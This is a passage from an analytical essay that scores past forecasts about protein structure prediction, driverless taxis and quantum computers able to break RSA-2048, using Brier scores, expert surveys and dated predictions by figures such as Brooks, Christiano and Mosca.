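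Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021) had a clear date but came a year too late to test whether forecasters anticipated the capability. It asked whether a company owned by Alphabet, DeepMind's parent, would win the 2022 round. The 127 forecasters gave this a 90% chance, but no Alphabet company won, for a Brier score of 0.81. An essayist on Metaculus had given 40%, mostly because they doubted that an Alphabet company would enter, and scored 0.16. Both forecasts were only about who would submit the winning entry, not about capability. Nature's *After AlphaFold* reports that the most successful methods in 2022 all incorporated AlphaFold.

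Only a handful of remarks remain from before 2020. The team behind Foldit, a computer game in which players fold proteins, wrote in *AlphaFold*, a post about the 2018 result, that the problem was "still far from" solved. That was a fair description at the time, but it didn't include a date. AlQuraishi's two-round estimate had a date and a score, but it was conditional on the trend continuing and had no probability.

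In 2008 John Moult, who has chaired every CASP, and his fellow organisers added a category for refining rough models. They assumed that methods based on known sequences and structures could go only so far, and that atomic accuracy would require simulating the physics. Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who include Moult, acknowledge that the 2020 results suggest this was wrong, and AlQuraishi says he might have made the same mistake. This mistake about method probably led the organisers to expect atomic accuracy later than they otherwise would have, but nobody recorded the dates they expected.

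### What surprise after the event can show

Many people said afterwards that the result had astonished them. "I was in shock," AlQuraishi told Quanta Magazine (*How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It*, 2024). The Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan, then president of the Royal Society, said the result had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted".

People who were surprised presumably thought the result was unlikely, but their surprise doesn't show how unlikely, or when they did expect it. As with Fermi's ten percent, one such miss is not enough to show bad calibration. The sample is also biased, because people who expected the result were less likely to write about their reactions, and Ramakrishnan's remark appeared in the announcement by DeepMind (2020), which had an incentive to choose a striking quote.

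Some accounts deserve more weight than others. An Oxford researcher wrote on Blopig, a blog about protein informatics, that they had chosen a PhD topic on the assumption that no solution would come so soon. Committing several years to a belief is better evidence that someone held it than recalling it later. AlQuraishi's account is credible because it made him look worse. When readers praised his 2018 post for having predicted the result, he replied that he "most certainly had not". He had expected scores above 90 for most proteins only in the late 2020s, although he admits he never wrote that down. Even after hearing that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he guessed a median of 80.

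The specialist who described his expectations in most detail was wrong by less than a decade. Biologists who formed their views when progress was flat may have expected a solution to take decades, since a reasonable extrapolation then pointed to the 2040s. There is little sign that people who followed CASP closely in 2018 still expected that.

### Whether the problem is solved

Moult told the 2020 conference that AlphaFold 2 had "largely solved" the problem. Hassabis writes that DeepMind "finally cracked" it that year and has since published predicted structures for all 200 million proteins known to science. He and his colleague John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. AlQuraishi noticed that the researchers closest to the problem were the most united in accepting the claim, even though AlphaFold 2 had made their own projects partly obsolete. Reactions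 on social media were more mixed among people further from the field.

Part of the disagreement is about words. "Protein folding" can mean predicting the final shape of a single chain, the shape of several chains joined in a complex, the different shapes that one protein switches between, or the sequence of movements by which a chain folds up. CASP tests mainly the first of these, and its organisers claimed a solution only for single proteins. The date depends heavily on which meaning a forecaster had in mind:

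| Criterion | When met |
|---|---|
| Overall fold right for most single proteins | 2018 |
| Score above 90 for most single proteins | 2020 |
| Score above 90 for most of the hardest single proteins | Not in 2020, when about 30% reached it |
| Accurate structures of complexes | Not in 2020, when progress since 2018 was small |
| The range of shapes a protein takes | Still a main area of work in 2026 |
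| The process of folding | Not yet |

Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider the 2018 result a solution for most proteins by the classical definition. At the time, the Foldit team thought the problem was far from solved, and AlQuraishi said "We are not there yet." They had all seen the same scores, so a forecast of "solved by 2019" would have been right or wrong depending on who judged it.

AlQuraishi defends the word "solved" by distinguishing between science and engineering. Before AlphaFold 2, nobody knew whether an accurate method was a year or a century away. He argues that researchers now know one exists, and that most of the remaining problems, including complexes and proteins that contain metals, are a matter of effort. He makes an exception for understanding the folding process, which might take 5, 10 or 100 years, and possibly for predicting the different shapes a protein can take.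 This is a reasonable use of "solved", but it would make a poor criterion for resolving a forecast, because it depends on an expert's opinion of how hard the remaining work will be.

Stricter criteria for solving protein folding are easy to write, and they would give a later date. The prediction-market question *Will the protein folding problem be essentially solved before 2040?* requires better accuracy than AlphaFold 2, an explanation of the rules that link sequence to structure, and an explanation of how other molecules in the cell help proteins fold. It also requires predictions from a protein's own sequence alone, whereas AlphaFold 2 relied on the sequences of related proteins.

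The organisers have moved on to harder tests. For the 2026 round, CASP describes predicting sets of alternative shapes as "a major expansion area". Some of the test proteins have two or a few distinct shapes, each with a good experimental structure, so the assessors can score predictions in the usual way. Others have only several sets of lower-resolution measurements. The round also covers RNA and DNA structures with no known relatives, and complexes of proteins with RNA or DNA. A CASP special interest group on alternative shapes met through the autumn of 2025, and in November it discussed modelling them with physics-based methods, which AlphaFold 2 had shown to be unnecessary for most single structures.

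## Driverless cars

Computers mastered Go and protein structure prediction sooner than many people expected, but driverless cars have a reputation for arriving late, because companies promised them for years before any carried the public. How late they were depends on what "driverless" means. A taxi that covers part of one city with nobody at the wheel is a much easier goal than a private car that can go anywhere. The taxi is level 4, meaning no human has to be ready to take over as long as the car stays within set limits, such as a mapped area or good weather. A level 5 car would have no such limits.

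| Threshold | Date reached |
|---|---|
| First paid service with nobody at the wheel, in a limited area | October 2020 |
| Service in ten US cities | 2026 |
| Service in fifty US cities | Not yet |
| Private cars that drive anywhere | Not yet |

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened the first driverless ride service for the public, in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. It had charged for rides there since 2018, but with an employee behind the wheel. Waymo expanded into Phoenix itself in 2022. Holt (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public* that the company was in five cities by the end of 2025 and 14 by 1 September 2026, when it added Denver, San Diego and Tampa. The other eleven are Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta, Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando and Nashville.

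The exact count depends on the counting rules used. In *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, Herger (2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas on the same day. New cities also open gradually, starting with people on a waiting list. Waymo (2026) did not announce until October that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could download the app and hail a car.

Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026, according to regulators' data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. In February, when it operated in fewer cities, the company reported more than 400,000 rides a week across all of them. The figure in Herger's title would mean over 900,000 rides a week, but that figure is an estimate, since Waymo does not publish the size of its fleet in each city.

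Nobody sells a private car that can drive itself everywhere. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software still needs constant human supervision (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026).

### What the companies promised

In a 2015 TED talk, Chris Urmson, who then ran the Google project that became Waymo, said his eldest son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years and that his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen". This implied that driverless cars would make a licence unnecessary by late 2019. Waymo opened its first driverless service to the public about a year after that, and only in the Phoenix suburbs.

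The carmakers did worse. In 2016 Ford announced a car with no steering wheel or pedals for ride-hailing fleets in 2021, but never produced it. Since 2017, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, has kept a chart of 20 forecasts by industry executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks (2026) finds in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that none has come true, even late. Brooks defines "driverless" strictly, so another judge might count one or two as having come true late.

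Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has made the most promises. In 2015 he forecast a fully autonomous Tesla for 2018 and regulators' approval by 2021. Neither had happened when the Los Angeles Times published *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). In October 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls, but this didn't happen. In late 2024 he promised unsupervised driving "next year". In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks (2025) counted this as the eleventh year in a row that Musk had made such a promise.

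In July 2025 Musk told investors that Tesla's robotaxis would probably be available to half the US population by the end of the year, if regulators agreed. At the end of the year, Brooks found the service running only in Austin, whose metropolitan area has less than 1% of the country's population. Paying customers still rode with a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat.

These were all sales promises. The executives had products and shares to sell, and nobody asked them for a probability. Tesla's customers could pay for self-driving software years before it worked, and Brooks thinks many did because they expected their cars to earn money as taxis. The promises show what companies wanted buyers and investors to believe, but they are poor evidence of what engineers expected.

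### What people in the field expected

Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher from the Olympiad bet, left a better record of his forecast. In April 2016 he gave a 60% chance that members of the public would be able to hail a self-driving car in ten US cities by July 2023. Nearly everyone he spoke to disagreed, so he offered even odds and made about a dozen bets. In Christiano (2023), *self driving car bets*, he reports losing, since only Phoenix clearly qualified by the deadline.

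His Brier score on that question is 0.36, worse than the 0.25 he would have received for saying 50%. In hindsight, he thinks 30–40% would have been reasonable and 10% about as unreasonable as 60%. Of these forecasts, 10% would have scored best, at 0.01, but we can't determine from one outcome which probability was right.

Christiano's account of the people who bet against him is more useful than his score. Almost everyone he consulted in technology and academia thought 50% was too high, and the three people he knew who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. He therefore rejects the common view that experts were wildly optimistic, which he says is based on company valuations, vague headlines and "Elon Musk saying things". A high valuation doesn't require much optimism, because an investor can sensibly pay a lot for a modest chance of a huge market.

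Three people are a very small sample, and Christiano was recalling conversations from seven years earlier. None of the three seems to have given a number. If one of them had said 10%, the outcome would favour that forecast over Christiano's by 90 to 40, or a little over 2 to 1. Still, Christiano had lost money to these people and had no reason to flatter them. His explanation is that he had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field, while its consensus reflected knowledge of obstacles that specialists found hard to put into words. The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers does not settle the matter, because its question was about driving trucks.

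In 2023, a reader asked Christiano for a new forecast, and he gave a median of two and a half years, or early 2026, for driverless service in ten of the fifty largest US cities. Waymo reached ten in 2026, so he was right to within months, although the exact date depends on whether a city with a waiting list counts. When he made this forecast, he could look at the existing service in Phoenix and the public plans of an established company, whereas in 2016 he had to forecast the technology, the regulations and the business all at once.

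### Brooks's four taxi predictions

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), a list of dated forecasts that he promised to review every New Year's Day until 2050. He argued that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after its first demonstration. Most of the forecasts have the form "NET 2021", meaning "no earlier than 2021", and fail only if the event happens before the stated year begins.

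| Prediction | No earlier than | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Phoenix, 2022 | Correct |
| Such services over larger areas in ten major cities | 2025 | 2026 | Correct |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | 14 cities by September 2026 | Very likely correct |
| Driverless taxis in a major city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | 2032 | San Francisco, 2024 | Wrong, unless the service does not count as driverless |

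Brooks's 2021 forecast was right only because he had specified a major city. Waymo had opened a suburban service less than three months before the deadline. *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) discounted suburban deployments.

The ten-city forecast was safer, since Waymo operated in only three cities at the start of 2025. Brooks had imagined cars that people would drive for part of the day and that would work as taxis for the rest. No city has such a service, and he now thinks one is unlikely before 2050. The forecast is correct whether or not it is limited to such dual-use cars.

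Brooks declared the fifty-city forecast correct 18 months early, in Brooks (2026), *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He expected Waymo to finish 2026 with ten cities, and argued that it could not then grow fivefold in a year. It had 14 by September, so it needs to grow only about three and a half times. Going from five cities to 14 was growth of 2.8 times, and a repeat in 2027 would give

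$$14 \times 2.8 \approx 39$$

cities by the end of that year. Brooks will probably be right, but by a smaller margin than he thought.

He was wrong about the order of events. He dated a restricted service in fifty cities four years earlier than a service in even one city that let riders choose their stops. Waymo mostly skipped the fixed-stop stage and was picking people up across San Francisco when it operated in only three cities.

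### Does a taxi with remote helpers count as driverless?

In January 2025 Brooks acknowledged that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like" the one he had forecast for 2032. He added a "hemming and hawing" category to his scorecard rather than mark the forecast wrong. The category covers cases where a company seems to have delivered what it promised but people are secretly doing part of the work.

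Brooks argues that in 2018 "self-driving car" meant a car that drove itself with no further human input, and that Waymo's cars get human help. When a car cannot determine what to do, it can contact remote staff, who might tell it to ignore a traffic light that has lost power or to turn left instead of right. Gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Brooks adds that driverless taxis were supposed to be cheap because they needed no driver, and that every helper reduces the saving.

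A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much Waymo's driverless cars could depend on human help. The cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a human to confirm. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked intersections until Waymo suspended the service.

Waymo replies in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote staff answer questions from the car, which can reject their advice, but do not drive it. Senator Markey's office doubts that this arrangement protects anyone, because federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote worker.

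How often the cars need help is harder to establish. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to say. In 2025, Brooks cited reports of one intervention every one to two miles, and a year later he wrote of one every few miles. The California data that Hubbard analyses include 161,824 stops for remote assistance in 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, or one every 206 miles. That is less than a hundredth of the rate Brooks cited in 2025.

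Waymo's staffing suggests that its cars request help less often than every mile and a half, but more often than California's rate of stops implies. In February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, for cars driving over four million miles a week. A request every mile and a half would have left them about 16 seconds for each, which seems too short for anything but a quick confirmation. At California's rate of stops they would have had 36 minutes, which seems far too long. Some of that slack may be for emergencies, but the cars probably also make many requests that are resolved without a recorded stop.

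Brooks's critics say he changed the criteria after losing. In a Hacker News discussion of his *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01*, one commenter complained that nothing Waymo did could satisfy him, because even one intervention every 1,000 miles would add up to billions if every car in the country had the same rate. The pseudonymous writer gwern called his criticisms of Waymo "absurd to the point of dishonesty". A year later, in the discussion *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, another commenter accused him of "rules lawyering" and pointed out that Waymo had reported only one disengagement per 10,000 miles in 2024. Someone who had worked on such systems replied that the companies were the ones doing the lawyering. Disengagements include only returns to full manual control, so remote advice isn't counted.

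The critics have the better case on remote staff, because Brooks's 2018 forecast specified a "driverless 'taxi' service" and did not mention remote help. Brooks says he implicitly meant level 4. But since 2021 SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels, has said that a car can receive remote advice while driving without a driver.

Brooks has also been inconsistent about whether services with remote operators count as driverless. He agreed to count them towards the fifty cities, which was generous because it made that forecast easier to refute. By the same standard, his 2032 forecast failed in 2024. If remote help disqualifies a service, all four forecasts stand, but only because no taxi service has ever been driverless by that definition.

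His phrase "arbitrary pick and drop off locations" gives him a better defence, because Waymo chooses where to collect him and rarely drops him right at his house. Passengers therefore don't have quite the free choice he described. But a short walk at each end is a small difference, and it seems very unlikely to take until 2032 to remove.

### What a "no earlier than" date leaves out

A forecast that something will happen no earlier than 2032 gives a low probability to every year before 2032 but doesn't specify how likely any later year is. People who expect the event in 2033, in 2090 or never can all agree with it. It therefore doesn't help a taxi driver estimate how long the job will last, or a city decide whether to build a car park.

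A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date. Brooks predicted that the first freeway lane reserved for driverless cars would come no earlier than 2021. No such lane exists in 2026, but the forecast still counts as correct. He also predicted that electric cars would make up 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. They made up less than 8.5% in 2025, so he scores the forecast as correct while admitting that the date was probably "wildly optimistic". A forecaster could build an excellent record by predicting "no earlier than 2028" for every difficult technology, without knowing much about any of them.

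One of Brooks's defenders on Hacker News replied that the forecasts were bold in context, because he was contradicting executives who had promised driverless cars within a few years. Brooks did disagree with Musk when he said "not before 2021" at the start of 2018, and he was right. But this only shows that he was more accurate than people with a commercial interest in the technology. Christiano's acquaintances in the field were sceptical too.

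Brooks gave no probabilities, so the four taxi forecasts have no Brier score. Suppose, though, that he had been 95% sure of each. If all four hold, his score is 0.0025, which is almost perfect. If the 2032 forecast has failed and the other three hold, it is

$$\frac{3 \times 0.05^2 + 0.95^2}{4} \approx 0.23$$

which is barely better than answering 50% every time. Nearly all of his apparent skill on taxis therefore depends on whether a car that can ask for advice is driverless.

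Brooks gave end dates for some of his forecasts, which made them more informative. He predicted that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area no earlier than 2027 and by 2031, so an earlier or later ban would prove him wrong. No city has announced such a ban, and he already considers the 2031 date "in grave danger".

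## Quantum computers that can break encryption

Forecasters of code-breaking quantum computers have a clearer criterion than Brooks had for driverless taxis. Since 2019 the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body for the financial industry, has sponsored a yearly survey of quantum-computing experts. In every survey, experts estimate the chance that someone will build a quantum computer that can factor a 2048-bit number within 24 hours. They give separate estimates for the next 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years.

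Much of the world's encrypted data relies on RSA encryption. In its common form, RSA-2048, the public key contains a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can read the messages, but ordinary computers would need far too long to find them. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could do it efficiently by finding the length of a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and keep the remainders, which run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the length is four. Half of four is two, and 7² is 49. The numbers on either side of 49, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15, respectively. For a 617-digit number, the pattern is too long for an ordinary computer to find.

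### One set of answers, two averages

Michele Mosca and Marco Piani of the company evolutionQ run the survey. They invite people from a list of more than a hundred leading researchers, and try to keep the 2019 respondents so they can track how opinions change. Shor has taken part. EvolutionQ sells services for replacing vulnerable encryption, and the reports disclose this interest.

Respondents choose one of seven answers for each period. Mosca and Piani (2024), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, give the full counts for that year's 32 experts:

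| Answer | Range it covers | Experts choosing it for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely | 0–1% | 4 |
| Very unlikely | 1–5% | 11 |
| Unlikely | 5–30% | 7 |
| Neither likely nor unlikely | 30–70% | 5 |
| Likely | 70–95% | 3 |
| Very likely | 95–99% | 2 |
| Extremely likely | 99–100% | 0 |

They made the ranges uneven because a risk manager cares more about the difference between 1% and 5% than about the difference between 30% and 35%. To get a single figure, they average the answers twice. The "pessimistic" average uses the bottom of each range:

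$$\frac{4(0) + 11(1) + 7(5) + 5(30) + 3(70) + 2(95)}{32} \approx 19\%$$

The "optimistic" average, which uses the top of each range, is 34%. These labels make sense for someone who wants a quantum computer, but the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein has pointed out that a late arrival is good for security. "Lower" and "upper" are therefore clearer names.

The gap between 19% and 34% comes only from the width of the ranges, and it understates how much the experts disagree. Four gave less than 1% and two gave more than 95%. The five most confident experts account for two-thirds of the 19% average, while the median expert chose "unlikely".

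### The ten-year estimates

| Survey | Experts | Lower and upper average for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40 | 10–27% |
| 2023 | 37 | Upper average 31% |
| 2024 | 32 | 19–34% |
| 2025 | 26 | 28–49% |

The first two rows come from the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2022* (2022) and *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* (2023), and the last comes from Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*. Mosca and Piani called the 2024 upper average of 34% a record, so the upper average in the 2019 to 2021 surveys was no higher than that. The 2024 range for ten years was 19–34%. Some accounts give it as 14–34%, including a 2026 review by the security consultant Marin Ivezic that is also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, but 14% was the upper average for five years.

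Part of the rise is due to the later deadline. "Within ten years" meant by 2032 in the 2022 survey and by 2034 in the 2024 survey, so the estimate would have risen even if nobody had changed their mind. In 2022 the lower average was 10% for 2032 and 31% for 2037. A straight line between them gives about 18% for 2034, and the 2024 panel's answer was 19%, so the experts' views hardly changed over those two years.

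Answers did change in the 2025 survey. The same calculation on the 2024 answers gives 23–40% for 2035, while the 2025 panel gave 28–49%. Of the 15-point rise in the upper average, about six points came from the forecast period ending a year later and about nine from different answers.

### The dip of 2022 and 2023

The ten-year figures in the table never fall, but the experts became more doubtful about particular dates for a while. *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (Sevilla and Riedel, 2020) reports that half the experts in the 2019 survey thought a code-breaking machine likely or highly likely by 2035. In 2024 only 5 of 32 chose "likely" or higher for 2034, and in 2025 6 of 26 did so for 2035. If Sevilla and Riedel also counted the middle answer as "likely", the share fell from half in 2019 to 31% in 2024 and returned to half in 2025. Either way, the experts did not expect the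 machine any sooner in 2025 than in 2019, despite six years of progress.

Mosca and Piani attribute the dip in 2022 and 2023 to lower expectations after the pandemic, when venture capital became scarcer and some research programmes paused. The 2022 report had already suggested that the 2021 answers might have been unusually optimistic, which fitted what the experts said about funding at the time. Both explanations are plausible, but the panel also shrank from 47 people in 2021 to 26 in 2025, and by 2024 only 14 had answered every survey.

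The average forecast of a panel this small can change without anyone changing their mind. If the six most sceptical people had left the 2024 panel, its upper average would have risen from 34% to 42%. Ivezic exaggerates in arguing that two or three people choosing a different range could produce a dramatic change. In a panel of 26, one person switching from "unlikely" to the middle answer adds 1.5 points to the upper average, so a 15-point rise would take ten such switches. However, answers vary so much that two random panels of these sizes would differ by nine points or more about a third of the time. Repeat respondents make the real surveys steadier than that, but the 2025 jump is still weak evidence that opinion changed in the field as a whole.

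The absence of experts based in China from the 2025 panel may matter more, since many of the respondents consider China the most likely challenger to North America. The panel had 12 experts from Europe and 9 from North America.

### Forecasts that have fallen due

The five-year forecasts from 2019, 2020 and 2021 can now be scored, and no quantum computer can yet break RSA-2048. In June 2026 the best machines had about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, according to Gershteyn and Alber (2026), in *Quantum Horizon*. Because physical qubits make frequent errors, engineers combine many of them into one reliable "logical" qubit. No machine had more than about a hundred logical qubits, and breaking RSA-2048 takes more than a thousand.

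The upper five-year average in those three surveys was at most 14%, so the group's Brier score is 0.02 or better. That is close to the perfect score of zero, which someone who answered 0% every time would have earned. The outcome also favours a sceptic who said 1% only slightly over the panel, with a likelihood ratio of 99 to 86. The three surveys covered overlapping years, so three correct answers provide little more evidence than one.

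In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015), Mosca estimated a one-in-seven chance that someone would break RSA-2048 by 2026 and a one-in-two chance by 2031. With less than a month of 2026 left, the first forecast is almost certain to resolve no, which would give it a Brier score of about 0.02. Mosca thought a no was six times as likely as a yes, so he gets little credit for that result. An observer would need about 21 unrelated events, none of which happened, to favour by 20 to 1 a forecaster who gave each event a 1% chance over one who gave each a one-in-seven chance.

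The second date will be a better test. Anyone who still accepts Mosca's 2015 figures should now put the chance of a machine by 2031 at

$$\frac{1/2 - 1/7}{1 - 1/7} = \frac{5}{12} \approx 42\%$$

The experts he surveys have been more doubtful. In 2022 their averages for 2032, a year later, were 10% and 27%.

Bernstein has kept the same date for longer. His median for a public quantum attack on RSA-2048 has been 2032 from the start, and he made public bets on it at even odds in 2014, 2017 and 2023. He repeated the date in a microblog post (Bernstein, 2026) and gave a 50% chance that someone will carry out such an attack in secret by 2029.

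That second forecast shows a weakness in the survey's criterion, which a machine built in secret would also meet. An intelligence agency that built one would have good reason to hide it. In the 2025 survey, most of the 22 experts who answered a question on covert research thought such research could shift the timeline by two years or more. The outcomes scored here therefore mean only that no machine is publicly known, and a secret one would change them.

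Other well-known estimates are harder to score. In August 2015 the security writer Bruce Schneier mentioned a "30-to-40-year estimate" for practical quantum computers in his post *NSA Plans for a Post-Quantum World* (Schneier, 2015). He withdrew it in a note added to the same post, deferring to the expertise of the US National Security Agency, which was acting as if the machines would come much sooner. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published a "conservative" estimate that code-breaking machines would probably exist within 16 years. An Ericsson cryptographer took this to mean that cautious people should prepare for a machine by 2040, but that investors should not count on one. Bashiri (2025), writing for the BSI in a discussion of its study *The status of quantum computer development*, replied that the office did consider a machine within 16 years highly probable.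 The BSI had shortened the estimate from 20 years, largely because of Google's recent error-correction results. In December 2025 it added that the time could fall to about ten years if new error-correcting codes worked well.

### The machine needed keeps getting smaller

The survey question has stayed the same since 2019, but researchers have found ways to break RSA-2048 with much smaller machines. In 2010, researchers thought it would take about a billion physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) lowered the estimate to 20 million, and *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) lowered it to under one million. Both of these estimates are for the same hardware, a square grid of qubits that interact only with their neighbours and make an error in one operation out of a thousand, so the reduction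 between them came entirely from better methods.

The biggest change was in the arithmetic. Shor's algorithm had seemed to need a register large enough to hold the entire 2048-bit number. In 2024 Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher found a way to work with remainders after division by many small primes and keep only an approximate result. This cut the number of logical qubits about sixfold but required roughly a thousand times as many of the most resource-intensive operations. Gidney reduced the number of these operations more than a hundredfold, packed idle qubits more tightly, and used less space to prepare the special states that the operations consume.

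The estimates from 2026 are lower still, but most of them assume different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) uses error-correcting codes that fit more logical qubits into the same machine, but they require connections between distant qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) uses atoms that lasers can move around. The 10,000 in its title is for breaking elliptic-curve encryption. The smallest machine for breaking RSA-2048 would have about 11,000 qubits and run for a very long time. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), from October, uses qubits whose design makes one of the two kinds of quantum error very rare.

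| Estimate | Hardware | Physical qubits | Time to break one key | Within 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Grid | 20 million | 8 hours | Yes |
| May 2025 | Same grid | Under 1 million | Under a week | No |
| February 2026 | Long-distance connections | Under 100,000 | A month | No |
| February 2026 | Long-distance connections | 400,000 | One day | Just about |
| March 2026 | Movable atoms | 102,000 | 97 days | No |
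| October 2026 | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days | No |

The last column matters for scoring because a machine that broke a key in three days would count as a no under the survey's rule, even though it would be a disaster for anyone relying on RSA. The estimated number of qubits needed to meet the survey's threshold has fallen from 20 million in 2019 to about 400,000.

The smallest machine may not be the easiest to build. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), a Google paper, compares estimates only when they assume similar hardware. It argues that a larger machine with simple connections is better understood, and probably more feasible, than a smaller one in which each qubit connects to ten others. For similar reasons, *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (May 2026) presents a design that uses half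 a million atoms. It puts the possible minimum below 100,000, but only with error-correcting codes that are still slow to decode.

### What the hardware trend left out

Sevilla and Riedel extrapolated progress in quantum hardware in 2020, and gave less than a 5% chance of a machine able to break RSA-2048 before 2039. They combined the number of physical qubits and the error rate into one index, an estimate of how many logical qubits a machine could support, and set the threshold at 4,100. At an error rate of one in a thousand, their formula requires 63² physical qubits for each logical one, so the machine would need

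$$4{,}100 \times 63^2 \approx 16\ \text{million}$$

physical qubits. That was a sensible target in 2020, close to the estimate of 20 million from the year before. Five years later Gidney had made it at least 16 times too high. Sixteen is four doublings, and Gershteyn and Alber assume that the largest machines double in size every 1 to 2.5 years. On that assumption, better methods saved 4 to 10 years of hardware progress that Sevilla and Riedel's model had no way to include. They regarded their assumptions as generally optimistic, but those assumptions concerned hardware. Bernstein lists ignoring advances in algorithms as a common mistake in these forecasts.

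One of their forecasts can already be checked. They gave a less than 5% chance that superconducting hardware would achieve proof-of-concept fault-tolerant computing, defined as a score of at least one on their index, before 2026. Google's 105-qubit Willow chip kept a logical qubit intact more than twice as long as its best physical qubit, but even at an error rate of one in a thousand, 105 qubits score only about 0.03. The forecast was therefore right by its own definition, though Willow might have come close under a looser definition of "proof of concept".

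Ivezic concludes from the falling qubit estimates that an annual opinion survey can't keep up. The experts surveyed in 2025 mentioned Gidney's paper, but the survey closed before the 2026 designs appeared, which is a good reason to treat the 28–49% as out of date. That doesn't justify replacing the experts with qubit estimates, which are for machines that nobody has built and include no dates. A forecaster still has to judge how fast the hardware will improve and how long engineers will need to make it work at scale.

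Gershteyn and Alber combine surveys, which point to a date around 2038 to 2040, with their hardware model, which points to about 2052. The model allows for falling qubit requirements and a delay of 2 to 12 years in making a large machine reliable. Weighting the surveys and the model equally, they get about a one-in-six chance by 2035, 30% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. They have no principled reason for equal weights, and other reasonable choices put the 2035 figure between 8% and 24%.

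### Factoring with ordinary computers

Better methods have proved forecasts about factoring wrong before. In August 1977, Martin Gardner's column in Scientific American introduced RSA to the public, with a $100 prize for decoding a message protected by a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129. Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. In April 1994, about 600 volunteers sharing the work over the internet factored RSA-129 after eight months.

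Rivest calculated his figure for the best method and the fastest computers of 1977. Readers naturally took it as a forecast of when someone would succeed, though it wasn't really one. The volunteers had many more computers and also the quadratic sieve, a much faster method that the mathematician Carl Pomerance devised in 1981.

In 2026 RSA-260 (260 digits, or 862 bits) became the largest RSA challenge number to be factored. RSA-2048 is still far out of reach of ordinary computers. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that it would take roughly ten billion times as much work as RSA-260. If the available computing power doubled every two years, it would take almost 70 years to grow that much. This assumes that factoring methods stay the same, which the 1977 estimate gives reason to doubt.

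### Deadlines for replacing RSA

Organisations have to act well before the most likely date for a machine that can break their encryption, because an attacker can copy encrypted data now and decrypt them once the machine exists. According to Mosca's inequality, data are at risk if the years they must stay secret plus the years needed to replace the encryption exceed the years until the machine arrives. A hospital that must protect its records for ten years and needs five to change its systems is therefore already late if the machine arrives within 15 years. The 2025 panel put the chance of a machine arriving within 15 years at 51–70%.

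Governments have accordingly set deadlines for switching to quantum-safe encryption. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology plans to deprecate RSA in 2030 and disallow it in 2035, according to Encryption Consulting's *New Google research shows RSA 2048 could be broken sooner than expected*. The European Commission wants operators of critical infrastructure to finish switching by the end of 2030, and Canada has given its federal departments until the end of 2031 for their most important systems. Google's own deadline is 2029, according to Improve the News's *Google Sets 2029 Deadline for Quantum-Safe Encryption*. Bernstein gives even odds of a secret attack by that year and of a public one by 2032.

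## Surveys that covered hundreds of technologies at once

Famous cases such as Go, protein structure, driverless cars and code-breaking computers may be unrepresentative. A fairer test is to check every item on a long list of forecasts made at the same time. Researchers have drawn up such lists since the 1960s, but only a few have gone back to check them.

### The RAND study of 1964

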